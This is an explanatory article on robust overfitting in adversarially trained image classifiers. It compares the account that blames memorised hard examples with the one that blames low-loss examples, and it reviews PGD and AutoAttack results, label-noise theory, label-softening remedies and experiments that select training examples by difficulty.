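# Do high-loss or low-loss training examples cause robust overfitting? The two accounts and how to test between them

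## Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Robust overfitting arises when engineers train image classifiers to withstand deliberately altered inputs. The classifier first gets better at handling altered versions of images it has never seen, then gets worse, even as it keeps improving on altered training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named the effect and found it on four datasets. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

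### Adversarial examples and the training objective

A classifier that labels ordinary photographs well can mislabel a photograph that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice. The changed photograph is called an adversarial example. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes (such as airplane, frog and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

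The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change an image. In the most common version, the ℓ∞ threat model, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual choice is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 threat model instead caps the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier classifies correctly under attack.

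Training uses the loss to measure how wrong the classifier is on an image. Nearly all of this work uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same probability, which is no better than guessing, also has a loss of 2.30. The loss grows without bound as the probability approaches zero, and is 4.61 at a probability of 0.01.

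An example's loss only partly determines whether the model classifies it correctly. If the loss is below 0.69, the true class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is right. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that some other class has a higher probability than the true one, so the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has perturbed to raise their loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. On a finite training set it reads:

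$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a training image, y_i its label, δ_i the perturbation, f_θ the network with weights θ, and ℓ the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make these worst-case losses small.

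Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). For one image it goes like this:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
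4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and go to step 2.

As a formula, with t counting the steps:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

A typical training run uses ten steps of 2/255, for a total of 20/255. Each pixel value can change by −8/255 to +8/255, a range of 16/255, so the attack can move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. To check whether PGD could still get stuck at a poor local maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached all had similar losses.

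After the attack, the optimizer updates the weights with one ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. A new attack on the updated network then perturbs the next batch. An image's adversarial loss therefore depends on the current network as well as the image, and can be 3 early in training and 0.1 near the end.

### The fall in robust accuracy

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. They trained for 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so measuring only ordinary accuracy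 would not have revealed the problem.

A large gap between training and test results was already familiar. Schmidt and colleagues had reported in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a CIFAR-10 network reached only 47% adversarial test accuracy, about 50 points below its training accuracy. Such a gap can open without test accuracy falling, but Rice and colleagues found that test accuracy does fall as training continues. This was unusual for deep learning, where people routinely train networks to near-zero training error without harming test performance.

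The effect also appeared on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits; CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes; and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table below gives accuracies, converted from the error rates that Rice and colleagues reported.

| Dataset | Threat model | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
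| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows deserve less weight than their size suggests, because Rice and colleagues continued training models that others had released, and the final ℓ∞ figure varied by almost 9 points from epoch to epoch.

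Robust overfitting can occur without a sudden cut in the learning rate, though a low learning rate may be necessary. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy starts to fall right after the learning rate drops. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but accuracy still fell, and from lower peaks. On SVHN, the fall began before any cut. That run started from a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and Rice and colleagues thought this was probably already below the threshold that triggers robust overfitting. Wider networks reached higher peaks, but their accuracy then fell too.

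The remedy that worked was early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch where it did best. To choose that epoch without using the test set, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and picked the best epoch on those. With PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network that much of the later work also uses, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that did best on the test set.

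They then trained the same network to the end with each of several standard remedies for overfitting, using the best setting for each. Penalising large weights left final robust accuracy at 47.0% (ℓ1 penalty) or 44.8% (ℓ2 penalty). Cutout, which masks out a patch of each training image, reached 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 50.9%. None of them matched early stopping, and combining them with early stopping gained little over early stopping alone. Extra data was the one exception. With 500,000 additional images labelled by a standard classifier, the best epoch reached 59.8%, but accuracy then varied so much between epochs that the final average was only 52.9%.

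Plain PGD training with early stopping also matched the 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary against robust accuracy. Before this result, TRADES had looked like a clear advance on plain PGD training.

### A stricter test and a standard run

All of these accuracies come from PGD attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to PGD's fixed step size, which can be wrong for a given network, and its use of cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant before they are converted to probabilities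 can cause this without changing any predictions, so a network may pass a PGD test because it is overconfident rather than robust.

Croce and Hein's alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack can never be higher than under any one of them. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models with deterministic defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 points. The early-stopped CIFAR-10 model of Rice and colleagues fell from a reported 58% to 53.42%.

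Robust overfitting is not an artefact of PGD, as a run in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows. The baseline, which is close to a standard set-up for the field, trains a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the learning rate divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The attacks are ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, and training uses ten PGD steps of 2/255. Yu, Han and colleagues tested the baseline with a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20) and with AutoAttack.

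| Test attack | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Best-to-last drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 52.29 | 44.43 | 7.86 |
| AutoAttack | 47.99 | 42.08 | 5.91 |

The standard deviation over five runs was below 0.6 points, so chance does not explain the drop. Under AutoAttack the drop is about a quarter smaller, but still close to 600 of the 10,000 test images. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) reports 92% robust training accuracy for standard adversarial training, more than 47 points above the test figure.

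### Dependence on the perturbation budget

The drop is smaller when ε is smaller. Yu and colleagues trained the same network with budgets from 0 to 10/255, testing each model at the budget it had trained with, and saw no robust overfitting when ε was small. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) compared budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and described the effect at 2/255 only as less pronounced. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found a steeper fall at larger budgets, and only a marginal decline after the learning-rate cut in ordinary training, where ε is zero. The three groups agree on the trend, which matters more than whether the effect vanishes at 2/255 or is just hard to see there. Any explanation has to account for why a stronger attack during training makes the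 later epochs more harmful.

### Whether it still happens

Robust overfitting still occurs in ordinary set-ups. Wei and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, and robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, much as it had in 2020. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, show the same rise and fall in standard PGD training. Changing the training method does not reliably help. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against shifts in the whole data distribution instead of perturbing each image separately, is still vulnerable to robust overfitting. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, need early stopping too. But the sharp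 drop there is in robustness to ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of all pixel changes), and it occurs even in runs that trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

Enough synthetic data almost eliminates the fall in robust accuracy. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 together with images from a diffusion model that was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They varied the number of synthetic images and kept the amount of training the same. Without synthetic images, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 9.08 points between the best epoch and the last. The drop was 6.86 points with 50,000 synthetic images, 5.43 with 100,000 and 0.80 with 200,000. With 500,000 or more, the best epoch came at the very end of training, and the best and final accuracies were within 0.15 points of each other.

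The original images still made up 30% of every batch in these runs, so each one came up about 120 times over 400 epochs, compared with 400 times in the run without synthetic data. Without synthetic images, the network fitted its training set closely, and the training loss approached zero in the final epochs. As Wang and colleagues added more synthetic images, robust accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set.

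This recipe now underlies much of the best work. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call it arguably the most effective answer to robust overfitting so far. With 50 million synthetic images and an extra training signal from the diffusion model, they reach 72.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists an even larger network at 75.28%. Anyone with a good image generator and enough computing power can therefore avoid robust overfitting in practice. But millions of synthetic images are a lot to add to a dataset of 50,000, and adding them changes so much at once that the improvement gives little indication of what caused the overfitting.

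The synthetic-data runs suggest that the harm comes from fitting the training set too closely. Late in a standard run, some images have had a low adversarial loss for a hundred epochs, while the network is only beginning to get others right. One group of researchers attributes the harm to the hard images with high loss, and another attributes it to the images whose loss is already low.

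## The claim that memorising hard examples is the cause

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, put the blame on the labels of hard images. Datasets such as CIFAR-10 come with one-hot labels, which give all the probability to one class. The cross-entropy loss on such a label reaches zero only when the network is certain of that class, so training keeps pushing towards certainty even when an image is ambiguous. Their argument has four steps:

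1. Some images naturally lie near a decision boundary, where the network's top choice switches from one class to another.
2. An attack can push such an image up to the boundary or over it, so a one-hot label is too confident for the perturbed version.
3. Early in training, the network fits the easier images. After the learning rate drops, it memorises the labels of the hard ones too.
4. Memorising those labels lowers robust accuracy on new images.

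They mean that a label can be right for the original photograph but too confident for its perturbed versions, not that people mislabelled the photographs. They add that the hardest images are difficult to recognise, and that some of them may be mislabelled.

### Why attacks affect borderline images most

Lee and colleagues analyse the second step with a two-class linear classifier. Suppose it turns a score s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for the true class, and the attack lowers every score by 1. The probability falls from 0.98 to 0.95 for an easy image with a score of 4, and from 0.73 to 0.50 for a hard image with a score of 1. The attack therefore adds 0.03 to the error on the easy image and 0.23 to the error on the hard one. Lee and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the gap between hard and easy examples, measured by the size of their loss gradients, is wider in adversarial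 training than in ordinary training and widens further as the attack budget grows.

Real networks show the same pattern. After the learning-rate cut on CIFAR-10, the average prediction error on the 10,000 hardest training images rose markedly with ε, while the error on the 10,000 easiest barely changed. The high-loss account therefore offers a natural explanation for why larger budgets bring more robust overfitting, which is that they leave more images with a label that no longer suits their perturbed versions.

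### Whether networks memorise hard examples

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested whether a network can memorise data under attack by replacing every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. The network could then fit the training set only by memorising which label went with each image. A Wide ResNet trained with TRADES reached 99.55% robust accuracy on the training set and 0.15% on the test set, so it had the capacity to memorise under attack.

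Plain PGD training failed to converge on random labels at any perturbation budget of 2/255 or more, whatever network or optimiser they tried. They traced the failure to unstable gradients, and fixed it by adding the loss on unaltered images early in training. This result fits the argument a little awkwardly, because plain PGD training also has the larger best-to-last drop (7.71 points against 2.77 for TRADES, averaged over three runs). But the argument only requires the network to memorise a minority of labels. When they randomised a smaller share of the labels, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the noisy ones, the same order as in robust overfitting.

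The timing also fits this claim when the labels are correct. Lee and colleagues separately tracked the 10,000 hardest training images, meaning those that networks misclassified most often during training. Robust accuracy on these images began to rise at epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped, and robust test accuracy began to fall at the same point. Training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change, so they attribute most of the fall in test accuracy to the hard images. However, accuracy can miss changes in how well the network fits easy images. If the network already classifies an image correctly under attack, its accuracy on that image cannot improve, but its loss can still fall from 0.3 to 0.01.

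They also tested memorisation directly by training one network with the 5,000 hardest images and another without them. The first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images and the second got 0%. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many correctly. Part of this contrast follows from how they chose the images, since an image counts as hard because networks keep getting it wrong. Still, training on the other 45,000 images does not help the network classify the hardest 5,000, so fitting them must be mostly memorisation.

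In another run, giving the hardest 5,000 images random labels left robust test accuracy on about the same course as with the correct labels. Giving the easiest 5,000 random labels lowered it. The network therefore seems to learn almost nothing about robustness from the correct labels of hard images. This does not show that those labels are harmful, because replacing one useless label with another would also leave accuracy unchanged.

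### Small budgets and stable rankings

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues base the explanation on two observations. One is that robust overfitting does not occur when the perturbation budget ε is small, such as 1/255, the example in their slides. Their argument predicts this, since a one-hot label suits almost every version of an image that lies very close to the original. But reducing ε weakens the attack on all 50,000 images, so the observation cannot show which images cause the overfitting.

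The other observation is that the same images tend to be hard for different networks. The researchers trained two networks with the same architecture from different random starting points, computed the adversarial loss of every training image under each, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient. This is the share of image pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.85, so (ignoring ties) the two rankings matched on about 92% of pairs. Between a Wide ResNet and the smaller ResNet-18 it was 0.78, or 89% of pairs.

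Difficulty therefore depends largely on the image and the dataset, not on the particular training run. This matters because if each network found different images hard, it would make little sense to say that their labels are unsuitable. But the coefficient of 0.85 has no bearing on the fourth step, that fitting these images lowers robust test accuracy. If the ranking is stable for the hardest images, it is also stable for the easiest, so someone who blamed the easiest images could cite the same coefficient.

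### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang turned the idea of unsuitable labels into a theory. They distinguish an image's true label distribution, which is the probability of each class given the image's content, from its assigned label in the training set. An attack changes the image and therefore its true distribution, but adversarial training keeps the label assigned to the original image. They call the resulting mismatch label noise.

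An attack can make a photograph of a cat ambiguous. If 70% of the perturbed images that look like it started out as cats and 30% as dogs, the true distribution is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, but the assigned label gives 1 to cat. The total variation distance between these two distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. A hundred images like this with their original labels are equivalent to a set with about 30 wrong labels.

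A network that gives cat a probability of 0.7 has a training loss of 0.36 on this image. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the training loss to 0.01. But if 30% of new images that look the same are dogs, the average loss on those images rises from 0.61 to 1.39.

The network still answers "cat" for those new images, however, so overconfidence by itself raises the test loss but not the test error. Robust accuracy falls only if fitting such labels also shifts the decision boundary for other images. Chengyu Dong and colleagues explain the fall with a general result that noisy labels raise a model's variance (how much its predictions would change with a different training sample). This is plausible, but the result comes from other work and does not show which test images the network starts to misclassify or why.

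Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the share p_e of perturbed training images with a wrong label:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_m\,(1-q)\,\varepsilon}{2L} \;-\; \frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned class on the unaltered images, which they call data quality. L limits how fast the true class's probability can change as the image changes, σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability, N is the number of training images, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The derivation goes as follows:

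1. The attack moves the image a distance ε in the direction in which the true class's probability falls fastest. The probability drops by roughly ε times the slope, less a correction for curvature.
2. The slope is at least (σ_m/L) times the gap between the current probability and 1. An image whose class is already certain sits on a flat top, where a small step changes little.
3. The assigned label stays the same, so the drop in probability becomes a distance between the true and assigned distributions.
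4. If two distributions are a distance d apart, labels drawn from one must differ from labels drawn from the other at least a share d of the time. Averaging over the training set gives the bound, and the last term allows for sampling error (about 0.006 for 50,000 images and δ = 0.05).

For small budgets, the bound grows with ε, as robust overfitting does. It also grows as the original images become more ambiguous, which connects the theory to hard examples. If every original label were certain, q would be 1 and the bound would not guarantee any label noise.

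This result is not an estimate of how much noise CIFAR-10 contains. The derivation assumes that the probability curves by at least σ_m in every direction, which is a lot to assume about images with thousands of pixel values. It also assumes that the attack targets a classifier that outputs the true probabilities. A second theorem covers real networks by grouping training images that lie close together, but if no two images are close enough to share a group, its error term exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions.

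The argument also depends on what "true" means. A change of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to alter what a person sees, so the mismatch nearly disappears if a person's judgement defines the true label. The argument works better if the true distribution is the best prediction any classifier could make from the features that survive an attack. An uncertain prediction can then be correct even when a person is sure of the label.

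### Signs of label noise

If adversarial perturbations create label noise, they should cause overfitting even without a fresh attack at every step. Chengyu Dong and colleagues tested this on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. They perturbed each image once, using an adversarially trained network, and then used standard training to fit a new network to the fixed images. The new network overfitted markedly when the perturbations were 16/255, but not when the images were unperturbed. They repeated the experiment with random Gaussian noise, which should not favour any wrong class. This time the network did not overfit, even though the noise was strong enough (up to 80/255) to bring test error to a comparable level.

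This control rules out the back-and-forth between attack and training as a necessary cause, and perturbation size as a sufficient one. It is less decisive about labels, because an attack differs from random noise both in its effect on the true class and in targeting the features that a network relies on.

They found another sign by training for much longer than usual. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training goes on. Researchers had reported it only in ordinary training, often with a large share of wrong labels in the training set. With a fixed learning rate, the robust test error of an adversarially trained Wide ResNet followed the same pattern, falling again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only got worse after its best point, and a small one kept improving throughout. Robust overfitting would then be the rise in the middle of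 this pattern, and a 200-epoch run would end before the second fall. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate effects.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, make a similar observation about the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. In ordinary training with clean labels, it can shrink to zero by the end. In adversarial training, it stays roughly constant until the learning rate drops, then climbs unevenly to the end of the run. Ordinary training on data with many wrong labels shows the same climb. Both findings make adversarial training look like training on noisy labels, but they describe the network as a whole, so they don't show whether the noise is concentrated in a few thousand hard images or spread thinly over all of them.

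### Remedies that soften or filter the labels

If confident labels are the problem, replacing them should help. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used temporal ensembling, a method from semi-supervised learning. For each training image it keeps a running average p of the network's past predictions on the unaltered image, and it penalises the network for moving away from that average on the perturbed one:

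$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i)$$

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \Big\{ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2 \Big\}$$

The hat on p means they rescale the average into a probability distribution. They set η to 0.9 and raised the weight w gradually to 30, so the one-hot labels dominate early in training and the penalty matters later. Suppose there are two classes, w has reached 30, and the average gives the true class 0.6. Moving the prediction on the perturbed image from 0.6 to 0.99 would lower the cross-entropy by 0.50 but raise the penalty by 9.1, so the prediction stays near 0.6. If the average is 0.97, a prediction of 0.99 adds a penalty of only 0.02. The penalty therefore mainly affects images that the network was unsure about before the learning rate dropped.

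They compared it with several alternatives on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Label smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability from the true class to the others for every image. Self-adaptive training uses averaged past predictions as labels. The distillation method trains on another network's predictions and averages weights over time. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, each on the examples in a batch that have low loss under the other, on the theory that high-loss examples have bad labels.

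| Method | Best, PGD-10 (%) | Final, PGD-10 (%) | Drop (points) | Final, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 52.64 | 44.92 | 7.72 | 41.84 |
| Label smoothing | 53.70 | 48.90 | 4.80 | 44.39 |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.81 | 53.31 | 0.50 | 49.73 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 54.89 | 53.80 | 1.09 | 49.83 |
| Co-teaching | 51.27 | 50.52 | 0.75 | 48.49 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.79 | 54.83 | 0.96 | 49.62 |

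Temporal ensembling removes most of the drop and raises the peak, but it lowers final accuracy on unaltered images by about two points, from 84.82% to 82.79%. The result held over three runs, with an average drop of 0.92 points, and on SVHN, where the drop fell from 7.54 to 0.69 points. The method helped less on a larger Wide ResNet, where the drop fell from 6.31 to 2.67 points. Lee and colleagues later retested it on another Wide ResNet with a strong adaptive attack and measured 52.84% robust accuracy, only about a point above the 51.80% from plain training.

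Co-teaching had lower peak accuracy under PGD-10, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues attribute to the training data that filtering discards. Its result may still be the most interesting in the table on the question of cause, because it keeps the one-hot labels and leaves out the suspect examples, and the drop from peak to final accuracy almost disappears. Final accuracy under AutoAttack is 6.65 points higher than in plain training. This is awkward for anyone who blames low-loss examples, since Co-teaching keeps them. However, it isn't a clean removal experiment, because the method also adds a second network, gives each network less data, and reselects examples as the losses change.

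Chengyu Dong and colleagues changed the labels themselves. They first trained one network adversarially, then trained a second one on labels that mix the first network's predictions with the original one-hot label:

$$\text{new label} = \lambda\, f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{one-hot label}$$

Here x′ is the perturbed image. The temperature T divides the first network's scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes the predictions less confident. They chose T and λ by how well the mixture predicted the labels of perturbed validation images, which for CIFAR-10 gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the first network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 after temperature scaling, the new label gives it 0.96, and a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.44.

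Under AutoAttack, the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank from 5.93 to 0.25 points, and final robust accuracy rose from 41.42% to 48.80%. On CIFAR-100, the drop shrank from 5.04 to 0.12 points. With the settings from earlier work (T = 2 and λ = 0.5), the CIFAR-10 drop was still 2.43 points. The values of T and λ that best predicted the validation labels also best prevented overfitting, as expected from the theory. The method's main limits are that it requires training a network beforehand and that it uses a single T and λ for all images, so it cannot correct each label individually.

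Daiwei Yu and colleagues avoid the extra network by mixing the one-hot label with a running average of the network's own predictions on clean and perturbed images. With this method, the drop under PGD-20 shrank from 9.3 to 0.5 points. They also list results for temporal ensembling, but these match Yinpeng Dong and colleagues' figures to the first decimal, so they are probably not a separate replication.

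Several groups have nearly eliminated robust overfitting by softening labels, most strongly for hard images. But the labels of easy images are softened too. With a label of 0.96, training no longer pushes an easy image's loss towards zero, so the same remedies could work if low-loss examples caused the harm. Yu, Han and colleagues reject the hard-example explanation. Soft labels cannot settle the dispute, because they change the training of both groups of images at once. A more direct test is to choose examples by difficulty and train with or without them.

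## Experiments that select training examples by difficulty

An experiment that trains with or without the hard images needs a rule for deciding which images are hard. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, take each training image's adversarial loss, average it over all the epochs of a run, and turn the averages into a rank between 0 and 1:

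$$d(x) = P\big(\bar L(x) > \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here L̄(x) is the average loss of image x, x̃ is a random image from the training set, and the second term counts ties as half. If an image has a higher average loss than 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its difficulty is about 0.9.

The 2021 preprint by Liu, Huang and colleagues, which has the same title, uses the opposite scale, with 0 for the hardest image and 1 for the easiest. The 2024 version reverses this, but some of its figures still use the old scale. In one of them, the easiest airplane images have values above 0.99.

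The rank describes a whole training run, so it can differ from an image's current loss. An image with a difficulty of 0.95 can have a loss near zero in the last epochs, once the network has memorised its label.

### How stable the ranking is

Liu and colleagues compare two rankings by the average absolute difference in difficulty per image. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about a third (Liu and colleagues give 0.375). Under PGD, the rankings from two 200-epoch runs of ResNet-18 differed by 0.016, those from runs of 100 and 200 epochs by 0.023, and those from ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet by 0.030. A second set of comparisons gives 0.086 for repeated PGD runs, so the ranking may be less stable than the first set suggests, but it is still far from random. The attack affects the ranking more than the network does. Rankings from PGD training and ordinary training differed by 0.171, so some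 images are easy to learn unaltered but hard to learn under attack.

Other groups, including Lee and colleagues, count mistakes instead of averaging losses. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021), Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang record the share of epochs in which the network classifies each image correctly under attack, rank the images by that share, and average the ranks over ten runs. They call the images with the lowest shares low-quality. Ranking by error instead of loss makes little difference, since Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between the two rankings.

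The easiest images in a class look much alike, while the hardest vary more and include some that are ambiguous or mislabelled. An effect attributed to hard images could therefore be due to labelling mistakes. Chengyu Dong and colleagues inspected their low-quality images and concluded that wrong labels are not the full explanation, noting that only a small share of the labels in such datasets are wrong.

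### Training on the easiest or hardest images alone

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training at 8/255, the random images produced the usual robust overfitting, while the easiest images produced none. With the hardest images, robust test accuracy stayed close to chance throughout, and neither training for 600 epochs nor changing the optimiser or learning rate helped. The pattern was the same with subsets of 20,000 SVHN images.

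The contrast depends on the attack. Models trained on the hardest images reached useful accuracy in ordinary training and in training with FGSM, a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step. When Liu and colleagues raised the PGD budget from 2/255 to 6/255, accuracy fell more steeply late in training for the random and the hardest images.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a Wide ResNet. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

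| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

The hardest images are almost as useful as the easiest in ordinary training, but adversarial training on them gives robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their runs that fitting hard examples causes robust overfitting, and they describe the run on the hardest images as the most severe case. That run is weak evidence, because a network at chance level has no robust accuracy to lose. It shows that a network cannot learn to be robust from these images alone, but not that adding them to 40,000 other images harms a network that has already learned something.

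The run on the easiest images used as many images as the random run and the same training procedure, but accuracy did not fall, so the fall must depend on which images are in the training set. This result also counts against the account that blames low-loss examples, because the easiest images have low loss for most of a normal run. However, the easiest images resemble each other, so selecting them also makes the training set less varied.

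In another set of runs, Liu and colleagues started with the easiest 10,000 images and added harder ones 10,000 at a time until they had the full training set. The extra images improved robust test accuracy only with early stopping. Hard images therefore seem to help before robust test accuracy peaks, even if they do harm afterward. For this reason, Liu and colleagues advise against simply deleting them.

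### When the network fits each group

In a run on all 50,000 images, Liu and colleagues divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average loss on four of them. At first, loss fell fastest on the easiest group. Late in training, it fell much faster on the harder groups than on the easier ones, while robust test error rose. Similarly, activations in the last hidden layer were large for easy images from early on but grew for hard images only late in the run.

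This is a correlation, and part of it follows from the definition of difficulty. An image ranks as hard only if its loss stays high for most of the run. If the network eventually fits nearly all the training images, the loss on a hard image has to fall late in the run.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. It drops at epoch 100 for all images, so it could speed up the fitting of hard images and separately lower test accuracy. A plot of average losses also makes changes in the easy groups look small. Suppose the loss on a hard group falls from 1.5 to 0.5 while the loss on an easy group falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The hard group's curve drops about eleven times as far, but the easy group's loss shrinks by a factor of ten and the hard group's by a factor of three.

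### The linear theory

Liu and colleagues support their experiments with two theoretical results. The simpler one concerns a linear classifier with two classes and more values per image than training images. If some boundary separates the training images even under attack, training turns the classifier towards the boundary whose nearest images are as far away as possible. These images have the highest loss, so the hardest examples alone determine where the boundary ends up.

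They then suppose that the data consist of several groups. In group k, the centres of the two classes lie a distance r_k on either side of the midpoint, and a small r_k makes the group hard. If the classifier trains only on group l, its robust test error is

$$R(r_l, \varepsilon) = \sum_k p_k\, \Phi\big(r_k\, g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where p_k is the share of test images from group k, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The function g increases with r_l, so training on a harder group gives a larger error.

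Suppose that r_k is 3 for all test images, and that g is 0.9 after training on easy images and 0.6 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rate is 0.3% after training on easy images and 3.6% after training on hard ones. With ε = 1, these rates rise to 4.5% and 21.2%, so the gap grows from about 3 points to about 17. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap always grows with ε under their assumptions.

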